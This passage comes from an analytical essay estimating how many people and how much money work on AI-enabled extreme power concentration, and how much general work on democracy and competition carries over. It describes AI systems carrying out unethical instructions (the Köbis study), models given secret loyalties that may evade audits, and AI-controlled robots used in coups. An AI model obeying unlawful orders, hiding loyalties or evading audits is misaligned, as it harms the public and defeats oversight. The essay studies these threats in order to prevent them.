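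Adding up organisations' own figures would introduce different errors. A law professor who sits on a human rights group's board could be counted three times, in a university's staff list, a professional association's membership and the group's annual report. An official at a competition authority might be counted even though she spends most of her time on supermarkets. Inequality research centres often share staff with economics departments. The total would look more precise than the rough population estimate but could easily be less accurate.

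### Estimates and crowdedness scores

The scores below use only the staff column of the 80,000 Hours scale, on which a higher number means a less crowded field. Counting a field's budget as well could lower its score. The widest group includes nearly everyone in the others, so adding the rows would count people more than once.

| Boundary | Who counts | Number of people | Crowdedness score |
|---|---|---|---|
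| Single-route count: secret loyalties | Full-time equivalents, 2026 | 1 to 10 | 12 to 10 |
| AI-specific count | Full-time equivalents, 2026 | About 12, possibly 4 to 60 | 9.8, possibly 10.8 to 8.4 |
| AI-specific count | Everyone identified above, including part-time contributors | 37 | 8.9 if all worked full time |
| AI safety, for comparison | Full-time equivalents at AI safety organisations, 2025 | About 1,100 | 5.9 |
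| Technology count | People who do this as a main part of their work | 500 to 5,000 | 6.6 to 4.6 |
| Widest count | People whose main work is restraining concentrated power | 10,000 to 100,000 | 4 to 2 |
| Widest count | Anyone whose job helps to restrain it | 100,000 to 1 million | 2 to 0 |

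## How much money goes to it under each boundary

The crowdedness scores so far are based on headcounts. The 80,000 Hours scale gives ten full-time workers the same score as $1 million a year, or $100,000 per worker, so a field scores lower by money than by headcount only if it spends more than $100,000 per worker. Research on advanced AI probably does. If a full-time specialist costs $150,000 to $250,000 a year, including overheads and computing, the AI-specific problem scores 0.4 to 0.8 points lower in the money column than in the staff column.

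Funding announcements can overstate what a field spends in a year. A funder might offer $4 million, award $3 million, and give its grantees three years to use the money. The field would then receive $1 million a year, which is the figure to use in a neglectedness score.

### The first public grant round

In September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of only one public round of grants for AI-enabled power concentration, a $4 million programme, though it said more money was available privately. The Future of Life Institute ran the programme, inviting applications in 2024 and later making 13 awards. Projects could last up to three years, with funding renewed annually. If the institute awarded the full $4 million and every project ran for three years, the programme would provide about $1.3 million a year.

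The institute expected projects to cost between $100,000 and $500,000, but some awards fell outside that range. The largest, according to the Future of Life Institute's *OpenMined Foundation*, was $1,661,750 for OpenMined, which builds systems for sharing data. The Future of Life Institute's *Formation Research* (2025) lists $80,300 for the small organisation that has since turned to work on secret loyalties.

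If the 13 awards totaled $4 million, the other 11 averaged about $205,000. A secondary website gives the total as $5.6 million, which would raise that average to about $351,000. Both averages are plausible for projects of the expected size, so they don't show which total is right. Using one total instead of the other changes the crowdedness score by only 0.3 points.

The purpose of the money matters much more. The Future of Life Institute has published summaries of nine of the projects, and the table sorts them by the boundary each fits best.

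| Project | What it does | Best fit |
|---|---|---|
| Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists | Investigates how AI developers gain influence over politics, information and the military | Technology count |
| CalMatters and The Markup | Track AI companies' lobbying and campaign contributions | Technology count |
| Index of authoritarian AI risks | Measures how AI helps concentrate power under all types of government | Technology count, possibly AI-specific |
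| Center for AI Safety | Prepares a call for research on safeguards that users cannot strip out of open AI models | AI safety |
| Formation Research | Forecasts how power structures could become permanently fixed, and looks for ways to prevent it | AI-specific count |
| Institute for Security and Technology, with the Institute for Law & AI | Develops guidance on national security in antitrust cases | Technology count |
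| Mila | Simulates AI-powered manipulation of public debate and tests defences | Technology count |
| OpenMined | Builds a system that pays data owners for each query and leaves them in control | Technology count |
| Review of mass surveillance | Maps likely scenarios for AI-enabled power concentration and weaknesses in current laws | Technology count, possibly AI-specific |

Only one of the nine is clearly about extreme entrenchment. Two others could be, depending on how far they look beyond present systems. The rest include two journalism projects, one on data markets and one on antitrust. Even if the four projects without summaries were all about extreme entrenchment, there would be only five clear cases among the 13.

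The imbalance in money may be larger. Formation Research's award is 2% of $4 million, while OpenMined's is 42%. OpenMined's project could weaken AI companies' hold on the economy by letting news organisations and research institutes charge for their data without handing it over. But it would do little to stop a president who controlled an army of robots, so an assessor who includes only work on extreme entrenchment would leave out the largest award in the programme.

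Funding totals $80,300 if we count only the Formation Research award and $4 million, about 50 times as much, if we count the whole programme. If all the money were spent in one year, the crowdedness score would be 12 for the award alone and 8.8 for the programme. So 80,000 Hours was probably combining a fairly broad funding figure with a narrow headcount when it cited the $4 million alongside its few dozen people. This mismatch makes the field look better funded than it is.

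The programme also shows how the same money can be counted twice. The Center for AI Safety is using its award to prepare a call for proposals. If some of the award later pays for research under that call, a list of grants could include that money as income for both the center and the researchers.

Even the Formation Research award is hard to assign to a single route, because it paid for work on lock-in in general and the organisation's research on secret loyalties may have drawn on other money. No funder seems to have published a figure for secret loyalties alone. At $150,000 to $250,000 per person, the one to ten full-time equivalents working on secret loyalties would cost between $150,000 and $2.5 million a year.

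### Longview's call

Longview Philanthropy could change the AI-specific figures quickly. In its 2026 call, Longview said that typical grants would initially be $100,000 to $2 million a year for 6 to 18 months, which works out to between $50,000 and $3 million in total. It was also open to proposals outside that range and to larger renewals for successful projects.

There seems to be no public list or total of awards yet. If Longview made one typical grant in each of its twelve areas, it would add between $1.2 million and $24 million a year. At $450,000 per grant, roughly the middle of the range of grant sizes on a logarithmic scale, it would add $5.4 million.

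Most of these grants should belong in the AI-specific count, but some would be debatable. One priority area covers building AI computing capacity in democracies, on the theory that power is safer when several allied countries have the hardware. A study of where to put data centres could qualify for a Longview grant, but someone else might classify it as ordinary industrial policy.

Longview's career funding can pay for a lecturer's release from teaching, a period of independent study or a postdoctoral job. A grant that lets an economist spend six months learning about the problem increases the field's budget immediately, but she may not contribute any research until the following year.

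### Private donors and general support

Public grants can account for only a small part of what the specialists cost. Twelve full-time workers at $150,000 to $250,000 each would cost $1.8 million to $3 million a year. The two clearest awards, $80,300 for Formation Research and $103,000 for Forethought from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025, total $183,300. The rest probably comes from private donors and organisations' general budgets.

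According to Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025), Longview and Coefficient Giving have both evaluated and endorsed the organisation and recommend it to donors in their networks. Gifts made on that advice may never appear on either adviser's list of grants. Coefficient Giving does not appear to have announced a grant of its own under the name of power concentration, but it may still have helped raise money for the work.

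Power concentration is only one of Forethought's subjects, so even with its complete accounts, an assessor would have to guess how much it spends on that subject. At the same cost per person as before, its 14 staff would cost $2.1 million to $3.5 million a year. If a third of their work concerns power concentration, $0.7 million to $1.2 million of that belongs in the AI-specific count.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants to wealthy donors including Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer, presents the same difficulty on a larger scale. Its 2026 list does not include Forethought, and no entry gives power concentration as its purpose. Almost all are described only as "general support". The fund had shown more interest in the subject when it invited applications. Its *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* set aside $2–4 million each for a "Freedom Track"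 and a "Fairness Track". In describing the first, the fund warned that AI could concentrate authority and perpetuate tyranny. In describing the second, it warned of concentrated wealth and of monopolies in advanced AI.

This makes $4–8 million on offer for work that includes power concentration, at least as much as the Future of Life Institute had offered. The list of grants doesn't show which track each grant came from, so nobody can use it to work out how much went to power concentration. Both tracks also had wider aims, such as protecting free speech and giving poorer countries more influence over AI.

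Three of the fund's 2026 recommendations illustrate the problem:

- The AI & Democracy Foundation received at least $338,000, up from $195,000 in 2025. Its name suggests the technology count, but an assessor would need to know whether its projects concern current AI or far more capable systems.
- The Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group, led by Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, received at least $1.35 million. If a fifth of its work concerns that threat, $270,000 belongs in the AI-specific count, which is more than the two clear awards to Formation Research and Forethought combined.
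- PauseAI Global, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI, received about $1.5 million. An assessor would include all of it or none, depending on whether a ban on superintelligence counts as a remedy for concentrated power.

Counting a fifth of the second grant and all of the third would add almost $1.8 million to the AI-specific field, nearly doubling the lower estimate of its annual cost. The grants may be spent over more than a year, so the increase in annual spending could be smaller.

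Some researchers are still looking for money. *Detailed threat models for AI-enabled extreme power concentration*, on the crowdfunding site Manifund, describes a project to work out, step by step, how today's AI could lead to entrenched control. Manifund returns donors' pledges if a project misses its minimum target. A request like this is evidence of demand for funding and doesn't belong in a total of money received.

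### Money from AI companies

The budget of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit connected to the AI company, could far exceed all these estimates. Its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* set out a plan to invest at least $1 billion within a year in health research, jobs, "AI resilience" and other programmes. The foundation says its resilience work includes protection against biological threats and independent testing of AI models.

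Some of those tests could help to find secret loyalties, even if they were mainly designed to find AI systems that pursue goals of their own. If 1% of the $1 billion paid for such tests, that would be $10 million, more than three times the upper estimate for the twelve full-time specialists. But the 1% figure is arbitrary, and all of the money might go to tests that wouldn't help against a human plotter.

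The foundation's community grants are easier to classify. In December 2025 it gave $40.5 million to 208 community organisations across the United States, about $195,000 each on average, and later added $9.5 million for groups using AI in their work. It has committed another $50 million for 2026. A charity that uses AI to serve its neighbourhood may help people who would otherwise miss out, but it does little to limit the power of whoever controls the best AI systems.

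OpenAI itself also gives grants, and in August 2026 its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced support for 14 independently led projects on economic opportunity and society's resilience to advanced AI. Research into sharing AI's gains could reduce the risk that one company or a small elite becomes rich enough to ignore governments. A project on retraining workers might fit only the technology count, or none of the counts if it has nothing to do with concentrated power.

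Donors with a stake in AI companies also have less reason to pay for work that would restrict those companies. Granted's *OpenAI Foundation Pledges $1 Billion in Grants*, an article for grant applicants, notes that the foundation's resources depend on the value of a single company. Its grantees' work can still be useful, and a company might sincerely want outsiders to test its models. But a billion dollars from this source may leave out work that a much smaller independent fund could pay for, such as legal action against an AI developer.

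### The technology count

In October 2025, ten American foundations announced Humanity AI, a $500 million programme to give people more influence over AI. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* lists five areas: democracy, education, culture, labour and the economy, and security. If the foundations spent the money evenly over five years and across the five areas, they would spend $100 million a year, including $20 million on democracy.

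How much of Humanity AI's funding counts as work on the power of technology companies depends on how the programme is described. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* (2025) presented the whole programme as an attempt to reduce developers' control over AI, which would put all $100 million a year in the technology count. But the foundations also want to help schools use AI well and protect artists from theft of their work, so a stricter assessor might include little beyond the money for democracy. The score for Humanity AI alone would be 6 under the broad count and 7.4 under the strict one.

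By May, the programme's shared fund had awarded only $8 million, or 1.6% of the $500 million, and set aside $10 million for an open call that summer, according to Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026). The announcement names seven organisations that received $500,000 each. Two of them clearly work on the industry's power: the AI Now Institute and TechEquity, which tries to hold technology companies accountable for economic harm. The Pulitzer Center, which helps journalists report on AI, could reasonably be counted too. The others include an art and memory project and a group preparing guidance on AI for colleges.

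The $500 million includes both the shared fund and grants that the foundations make separately. For example, the MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People* announced a set of the foundation's own grants in support of Humanity AI. The foundations might have made some of these grants without the programme, so the $500 million may not all be new money for the field.

Double counting is easy here as well. The Ford Foundation's *General support for research on diagnosing the harms* lists $367,500 for the AI Now Institute to study concentrated power in the technology industry between November 2025 and October 2026. Ford is also one of the foundations behind Humanity AI's $500 million pledge, so if it counts this grant towards its share, adding the grant to the $500 million would count it twice. The AI Now Institute's grants from Ford and the Humanity AI fund total $867,500,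 more than ten times Formation Research's award.

Other funders support people who resist digital repression. The Human Rights Foundation's *HRF Announces Support for Projects Advancing AI for Individual Rights* describes a programme that exposes how autocrats use AI and helps dissidents use open-source AI tools. The programme clearly fits the technology count, and parts of it could stay useful against much stronger AI systems.

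At $100,000 per person, the 500 to 5,000 people in the technology count would cost $50 million to $500 million a year. Humanity AI could provide a large share of that money in the United States, but competition authorities, universities and newspapers pay many of the other people in the count.

### Whether one grant belongs

The Ford Foundation gave the Brennan Center for Justice, an American legal research organisation, $250,000 to study how the national security system can use technology without violating people's rights. The foundation's *Core support for the Liberty & National Security Program's research* lists a two-year grant period, so the grant adds $125,000 to annual spending.

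An assessor interested in present technology would include it. Under the AI-specific boundary, inclusion would depend on the research. That boundary would probably exclude a study of how today's agencies buy personal data, but it would include a study of how Congress could supervise intelligence agencies run largely by AI.

Counting the grant would add about 5% to an AI-specific field's annual total of $2.4 million, but less than 0.1% to a technology field's $150 million. One doubtful decision about what to count therefore hardly changes the larger total, but a lenient assessor who counted 20 such grants would double the smaller one.

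The same organisation also runs the Emergency Powers Project, with money from Democracy Fund, an American foundation. The project prepares for presidents who might abuse emergency authority, a problem that need not involve technology. Democracy Fund's *William J. Brennan, Jr. Center for Justice, Inc* describes legal research and a group of academics and former officials who plan responses to possible scenarios. This work fits the widest count, but a leader using AI to take control might well begin by declaring an emergency.

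Funders can classify similar work differently, so their categories don't settle these cases. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *Bureau of Investigative Journalism* (2026) listed a $487,000 grant to the Bureau for reporting on AI, including the relationship between governments and the largest technology companies. That grant came from outside the power concentration programme, although the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists received its award for a similar subject under the programme. A total of the programme's awards would therefore include the funding for the Bulletin's articles but not the Bureau's.

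### The widest count and the cuts to democracy aid

Spending on restraining power in general is so spread out that any total is a rough estimate. If the 10,000 to 100,000 people who do this as their main work cost an average of $100,000 each, the total is $1 billion to $10 billion a year. Salaries in poorer countries are much lower, but many organisations also pay for court cases, election observers and grants to local groups.

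The bottom of that range looks too low. The National Endowment for Democracy, which supports activists and independent media abroad, had been receiving about $315 million a year from the US Congress. The Federal Trade Commission, one of the two main American competition authorities, had a budget of about $425 million in 2024, although much of its work is consumer protection. Together they had about $740 million, before counting any other government's aid or competition authority, or any centre that studies inequality.

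Philanthropy could add a similar amount. Granted cites a forecast that all foundations together will give $120 billion in 2026, and mentions a $100 million commitment by the MacArthur Foundation to protect democracy. If 1% of foundation giving went to work against authoritarianism and inequality, that would be $1.2 billion. Official aid is larger, at nearly $200 billion a year according to Arepo, so each 1% spent on courts, elections and honest government would be almost $2 billion.

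But the United States has cut its democracy aid severely since January 2025. That March, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the government was cancelling 83% of the programmes at USAID, then the country's main aid agency, and the agency closed in July. The cancelled programmes included support for elections, human rights and independent media. The National Endowment for Democracy sued the government in March to get its money released.

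These cuts make general work against tyranny more neglected, but they don't strengthen the case for choosing the AI-specific problem over it. If a third of the general workforce in the earlier worked example disappeared, the widest field's crowdedness score would rise by less than 0.4 points, and each remaining general worker would be worth about 50% more.

The cuts' effect on the value of a specialist's work depends on the carry-over fraction. If general work does nothing for the AI case, her work is worth the same as before, so her advantage over the average worker in the broad field falls from 200 to about 133. If the carry-over fraction is 1%, she has less outside help, which makes her work about 47% more valuable, and her advantage falls only from 9.5 to 9.3. In both cases, the cuts slightly favour general work.

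The calculation treats all general work alike, but American democracy aid went to other countries, and an election programme in a small country, now cancelled, probably did little to prevent a coup in the country that leads in AI. Cuts to American courts or congressional oversight would matter more for that threat, even if they involved less money. The aid cuts may also have left experienced people looking for work, some of whom could be good candidates for Longview's career funding.

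### Funding ranges and crowdedness scores

The spending estimates below multiply each headcount by a cost per person of $150,000 to $250,000 for the two narrow counts and $100,000 for the two broad ones. The spending-based scores for the broad counts therefore match the staff-based scores. The AI-specific spending figures leave out any new money from Longview's call. Twelve mid-sized grants from it would raise the annual total to about $7 million or $8 million and lower the score by about a point.

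| Boundary | Offered | Awarded | Estimated spending per year | Crowdedness score from spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-route count: secret loyalties | No separate figure | No separate figure | $0.15–2.5 million (2026) | 11.6 to 9.2 |
| AI-specific count | Up to $4 million from the Future of Life Institute (2024); $1.2–24 million a year from Longview Philanthropy if it makes one typical grant per area (2026) | $80,300 of the institute's programme on a strict reading, about $4 million if all of it counts (2025) | $1.8–3 million, possibly $0.6–15 million (2026) | 9.5 to 9.0, possibly 10.4 to 7.6 |
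| Technology count | $500 million over five years from Humanity AI (announced 2025) | $8 million from Humanity AI's shared fund (by May 2026) | $50–500 million (2026) | 6.6 to 4.6 |
| Widest count | $100 million from the MacArthur Foundation for democracy (2026), among many others | No reliable total | $1–10 billion (2026) | 4 to 2 |

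## How much general work carries over to the AI case

In its 2026 call for proposals, Longview Philanthropy describes extreme power concentration as possibly one of the most neglected problems of our time. Most of the areas it wants to fund already have active research communities, but those communities may have done little work on very capable AI so far. How neglected the problem is depends on how much of their existing work would still help if a small group controlled such systems.

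Nobody seems to have measured this carry-over, so the ratings in the table are judgments. "High" means that general work is at least half as useful as work aimed at the AI-specific problem, "partial" means between a tenth and a half, and "low" means less than a tenth. The ratings apply to the general work closest to the AI case, which for competition law means cases against technology companies.

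| Defence | Who already works on it | Carry-over |
|---|---|---|
| Competition law | Competition authorities, antitrust lawyers, economists | Partial |
| Limits on surveillance | Privacy lawyers, civil liberties groups, data protection regulators | High |
| Military command and coup prevention | Scholars of coups, military lawyers, campaigners on autonomous weapons | Partial |
| Whistleblower protection | Employment lawyers, press freedom groups, government inspectors | Partial |
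| Redistribution of income | Tax officials, trade unions, economists who study inequality | Low |
| Checks for secret loyalties | AI safety and computer security researchers | High |

### Competition law

Keeping several AI developers in business would help a great deal. Davidson and colleagues point out that projects with similar capabilities could use their systems to monitor one another's, which would limit the harm from any system with a secret loyalty. Competing companies also have a commercial reason to sell access to their best systems, while a lone developer could keep them to itself. But the market is already concentrated. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through APIs.

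But competition law mostly targets mergers and unfair conduct, and an AI developer could pull ahead without either. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains that when growth is faster than exponential, a small lead becomes proportionally larger even if everyone follows the same growth path. Suppose a developer's output is inversely proportional to the years it has left before some date, and the leader has 9 years left while its rival has 10. The leader produces 11% more. Eight years later, they have 1 and 2 years left, and the leader produces twice as much. An antitrust case that took several years might end after the gap had become too large to close.

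The law also works only if a government can enforce it. In one scenario from Davidson and colleagues, officials try to break up an AI company, and its chief executive orders his robot workforce to build drones and use them against the government. A law against private monopolies also wouldn't stop a government from creating a single AI project. Competition lawyers could do a lot to keep several developers independent early on, but much less once one was far ahead.

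### Limits on surveillance

Governments already use AI for surveillance, so researchers can study its effects directly. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compares news records of local unrest in China with government purchases from 7,837 facial-recognition firms, found by searching almost three million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation), its public security agencies bought about 0.20 standard deviations more facial-recognition AI in the next quarter.

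It was harder to tell whether the purchases worked, because the places with the most unrest also bought the most AI. The researchers therefore used the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest but is outside officials' control. They found that weather favourable to unrest raised it by about a quarter less in prefectures whose past purchases of police AI were one standard deviation higher. The effect fell by about half for a similar increase in AI and high-resolution cameras together. AI bought by bodies such as public hospitals and schools made no clear difference, so the result probably doesn't just reflect better-run local governments.

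The estimate of a quarter is statistically significant only at the 10% level in the simplest version, but at the 5% level when the researchers control for population. Beraja and colleagues also caution that they do not attribute China's political stability mainly to AI. Still, the technology of the 2010s seems to have weakened protest, one of the checks that general work against tyranny relies on. AI may also reduce the number of officers a government needs on the street, and so the number who might refuse to act against a crowd. Police departments hired fewer people in the year after they bought AI, and more of their recruits worked at desks.

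Restrictions on data would also help against much stronger AI systems. If the law keeps location records out of a police database, a better system cannot search them there. For surveillance, Longview suggests projects such as drafting model laws and finding alternatives to warrantless monitoring, which a privacy lawyer might already be doing. This overlap is the main reason to rate carry-over as high.

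Some existing protection comes only from a shortage of staff. Davidson and colleagues note that governments often don't fully use their legal powers because they lack the people. A law that lets the police watch anyone they suspect is much more dangerous when an AI system can watch everyone than when each suspect takes up several officers' time. The high rating also assumes that courts can still enforce the rules, so it applies less to work in countries where courts already can't.

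### Military command and coup prevention

Research on coups goes back decades. Singh's *Seizing Power* uses data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. It treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each soldier's best choice depends on what he expects the others to do. Davidson explains the theory in the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. Few soldiers want to fight their own side, so most will support whoever seems to be winning. Plotters seize a radio station and announce that they have already won, and if nobody objects, the claim starts to look true. A minority can win this way even if most soldiers prefer the old government.

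This part of the theory carries over well. If most officers took advice from the same AI system, someone who controlled it could tell them all at once that a coup had succeeded. Separate communication channels would protect against that, as they would against a captured radio station. But much of the book's detailed evidence comes from Ghana, as The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* describes, and Davidson told AXRP that coups are very rare in robust democracies. He thinks American soldiers' loyalty to the Constitution makes it very hard for a president to get their help with a coup. Robots that replaced those soldiers would have whatever loyalties someone gave them.

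One common defence against coups is counterbalancing, which means setting up other armed forces that could oppose the army. *Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin, 2018) used sixteen case studies and data on security forces in many countries to study it. Counterbalancing made coup attempts less likely to succeed, mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist and less by making it harder for the different forces to coordinate.

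That finding gives reason to doubt that buying military robots from two suppliers would protect a country from a coup. Robots have no careers or status to defend, so the second supplier's robots would resist a coup only if someone had designed them to. Davidson told AXRP that a plotter might need secret control of only 10% of the military's AI systems if the other 90% were built to do nothing in a constitutional crisis.

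Other research on coups concerns how rulers stay in power. Quinlivan (1999), in *Coup-Proofing*, studied Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria. Their rulers gave key posts to relatives and members of trusted groups, built a second army alongside the regular one, and had several security agencies watch the military and each other. They also trained professional officers and spent heavily on these measures. A president planning to escape legal limits could use the same methods, so a democracy would have to adapt them to restrain its leader as well as its generals.

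Quinlivan also calculated how many people a ruler needs to keep order. The United States has slightly more than 2 uniformed police officers per 1,000 people, while keeping order by force, as in Northern Ireland, may take 20. Syria's Alawites, the religious group at the centre of its regime, were 12% of the population. If every Alawite man aged 20 to 39 had joined the security forces, they would have supplied 13.7 people per 1,000. Saddam Hussein's tribe was 0.1% of Iraq's population and, on the same reasoning, could have supplied about 0.14 per 1,000, so he had to rely on many people outside it. A ruler with loyal robots would not be limited by the number of people in a loyal group.

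The limit applies more to holding a country than to seizing it. Capozza's *When Coups Win* models coups as coordination among elites, where arms, command and closeness to power matter and extra numbers add nothing. Even the older methods of holding power may work less well than they seem to. *The Myth of Coup-proofing* argues, using data on the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, that these methods give rulers more time but leave the general risk of a coup high.

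Several of the safeguards Davidson and colleagues recommend adapt familiar military rules. Orders to large groups of autonomous weapons could pass through several officers or need several officials' approval, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders. The weapons could also have an off switch that doesn't depend on the AI behaving as intended. General work carries over only partly, because a specialist in military law would know how to divide command but would need engineers' help to make sure the weapons followed that division.

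### Whistleblower protection

An executive who wanted to give an AI model a secret loyalty would currently have to hide it from many engineers. Secure reporting channels and laws against retaliation would protect an engineer who found it, even if they were designed for cases of fraud or pollution. Davidson and colleagues recommend such protections as a failsafe in case other ways of making AI development transparent fail.

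Whistleblower protections would achieve much less if AI systems replaced the engineers, because the law protects people who could lose their jobs and AI systems don't have jobs to lose. An AI system would refuse or report an unlawful order only if its developers had trained it to. Longview is interested in systems that would let AI used by governments report illegal requests, and in rules requiring officials to keep records of what AI agents do. Those records could partly replace an employee's testimony, but designing them takes different skills from defending an employee in court.

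Experimental evidence suggests that people's reluctance to follow unethical instructions won't carry over to AI systems automatically. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), people delegated tasks in which they could benefit from cheating, and AI systems were far more likely than human agents to carry out fully unethical instructions. Explicit, task-specific prohibitions reduced this but usually didn't eliminate it. However, cheating in an experiment is very different from helping with a coup, and developers could train later models to refuse more reliably.

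Much of the general work probably carries over while AI companies and government agencies still have large staffs, but little does once a few people can run them with AI. A rating of "partial" averages the two periods. That rating would be too high if the most dangerous decisions came late, when few employees were left to object.

### Redistribution of income

Efforts to share income more fairly depend heavily on workers' bargaining power, and 80,000 Hours argues that strikes and uprisings would lose their force if machines did all the economic and military work. A tax system that voters won while the state needed their labour might not survive once the state stopped needing that labour.

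Higher incomes also wouldn't necessarily give people control. 80,000 Hours describes a possible future in which most people have no political power but live better than today's richest, because their rulers choose to share the wealth. A campaign for generous public payments could succeed completely and still leave everyone dependent on whoever controlled the treasury.

Redistribution could help indirectly by preventing a crisis. Longview warns that sudden economic shifts could lead countries to nationalise AI development, which might concentrate power. Good unemployment support could make that less likely. Shares in AI companies, if people receive them while they still have political influence, might also last longer than a benefit that a government could cancel. But most existing work on taxes and welfare addresses neither problem, and the part that does would need redesigning for an economy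 with little human work, so little of it seems to carry over.

### Checks for secret loyalties

Many AI safety researchers already work on alignment audits, which look for hidden objectives in an AI model. 80,000 Hours says these audits help against both power concentration and AI takeover, because they make it harder for humans or AI systems to tamper with a model's goals.

Ordinary security work helps too. Davidson and colleagues suggest having several people review all the code used in training, splitting development between teams, and storing a digital fingerprint of the finished model so others can check whether anyone has changed it. These measures don't depend on strikes or mass resignations, but they do need independent people with access to the training data, the code and the model.

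An objective that a human plotter put into a model is in some ways harder to find than one the model developed by accident. The plotter may know which tests the auditors will use, and may be their employer. Security teams usually concentrate on outsiders and junior staff, but here they would have to restrain the chief executive. If one project were far ahead of its rivals, it might use its own AI systems to run the audits, and those systems could already have the same secret loyalty. Longview adds that a government could misuse some of these checks to control how companies train their models.

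Despite these problems, AI safety and work on AI-enabled power concentration share much of their technical work, so work on audits and internal security seems to carry over well. AI safety work as a whole carries over less, and some projects could make matters worse, such as a plan to put all advanced AI under one authority. But if only 10% carried over on average, the roughly 1,100 people in AI safety would contribute as much as 110 specialists, about nine times the dozen who work full time on AI-enabled power concentration. Most of them would not be counted among people working against authoritarianism and inequality, so their contribution could add to any from that general field.

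### Whether the defences would fail together

General institutions may be the main protection against AI-enabled power concentration, even if few of the people in them think about AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentration alone does not establish permanent disempowerment. Anyone who predicts it needs to explain why the available ways of correcting abuses would fail. 80,000 Hours accepts that existing institutions and regulators' normal response might be enough, since voters, the media and powerful people would try hard to keep their influence, but adds that they would have to be able to tell what was happening.

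Existing checks might also need only modest changes. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes extending competition, the separation of powers and companies' duties of care to AI. Its suggestions include independent oversight bodies that can demand evidence, and time limits on AI systems' authority to make decisions. If it is right, constitutional lawyers and regulators already know much of what the new field needs. But it does not test whether its proposed rules would hold against someone with far better AI than the regulator has.

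*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) gives a different reason to doubt that AI would help dictators. It argues that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure, because AI agents could break the law and undermine the regime, and the state would have no way to punish or motivate them. A ruler who replaced his officials with AI would then have to fear the AI instead. But this check on dictators would last only while AI stayed hard to control, and it would come with a greater risk that AI systems took power themselves.

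The opposing argument is that automation could disable many defences at once. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government must avoid antagonising its security forces, because they can refuse orders or stand aside while others overthrow it. AI could weaken that restraint and make protest harder. Soldiers, whistleblowers and strikers would all lose their leverage because none of them would be needed any more.

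This makes it risky to assume that several partial defences add up to a strong one. Suppose three defences each have a 50% chance of failing. If the failures are unrelated, the chance that all three fail is one in eight. If only automation can break them, and it breaks all three or none, the chance is one in two. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* makes the related point that organisations built on people are less likely to fail together than organisations that depend on the same few AI services.

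Laws that don't mention labour can still fail when people lose their leverage. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that institutions protect a weaker party by ensuring that the stronger one would lose from conflict, and last only if those losses stay large compared with what the stronger party can produce. Laws that still held after people had lost their leverage would protect them, but that protection would depend on the enforcer's goals. The paper is mainly about humans and AI, but in one of its examples a small group controls something the AI needs. The group stays safe until the AI is almost independent, while everyone else's fate depends on how the group treats them.

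The disagreement greatly affects estimates of neglectedness. Suppose 2% of the general workforce does work with a carry-over of 25% and the rest contributes nothing, so the average carry-over is 0.5%. With the inputs of the earlier worked example, a new specialist would be worth about 18 times the average worker in the broad field. If automation made all the general work useless, the figure would be 200 times.

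Someone who thinks these two cases are equally likely should average the results, which gives 109. Averaging the carry-over fractions first would give only 33, because a specialist is worth much more when nobody else's work helps. Uncertainty about carry-over therefore strengthens the case for the small field, as long as specialists can still achieve something in the worst case. If automation would also make their audits and command rules ineffective, 200 is far too high.

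Counting only people who work specifically on AI-enabled power concentration probably makes the problem look more neglected than it is in the early stages, when courts, employees and rival companies still have power. The count is a more accurate guide to a late stage in which a few people control most of the useful labour. General work could still matter a lot if it stops the world from reaching that stage.

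### What would give a better estimate

A survey could replace some of the guesswork. Researchers could pick 200 general projects at random and ask experts to compare each with a typical project on AI-enabled power concentration. Random selection matters because people asked for examples tend to remember the most relevant projects. The experts should include coup scholars, competition lawyers and privacy specialists as well as people from the small AI field, because each group may overrate its own work.

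Government records could show whether human checks weaken as automation spreads. Agencies will adopt AI at different times, so researchers could compare how often employees refuse orders, report wrongdoing or resign in protest before and after adoption. They would need to account for the number of employees left, and for the possibility that leaders automate first where staff are most likely to object. Beraja and colleagues faced a similar problem when studying police purchases and used the weather to address it.

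Experiments could test more directly whether officials and AI agents refuse unlawful orders. Köbis and colleagues studied dishonesty, but a similar study could give serving officials and AI agents the same fictional order, such as cutting off an opposition party's bank accounts without court approval. Realistic exercises could then replace a quarter, half or nearly all of a ministry's staff with obedient AI and record which defences still stopped an unlawful order.

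Longview's career funding could also help measure how much general work carries over. If experienced antitrust lawyers or military scholars produce useful work on advanced AI within a few months, much of their knowledge carries over. If they need years of retraining, their fields are still a good source of recruits, but are currently doing less about AI-enabled power concentration than their size suggests.

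## How the boundary has been used to argue about priorities

People in effective altruism have called politics crowded for years, most clearly when discussing American elections and democracy in general, but they have rarely said so about AI-enabled power concentration. Those who want more work on that problem usually start from the narrow count.

### Politics as a crowded field

In 2020, 80,000 Hours listed safeguarding liberal democracy among the problems that might be as pressing as its top priorities. It noted that political scientists, policymakers, historians and others already put "a great deal of effort" into this, and it wasn't sure how to improve on their work, but it thought parts of the area, such as voting reform and election security, were relatively neglected. Barnes and Buhl (2021), in *Towards a longtermist framework for evaluating democracy-related interventions*, still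 found it unclear how high a priority such work should be. 80,000 Hours' current profile, *Safeguarding liberal democracy*, repeats the remark about existing effort and rates the problem "sometimes recommended", below the top priorities.

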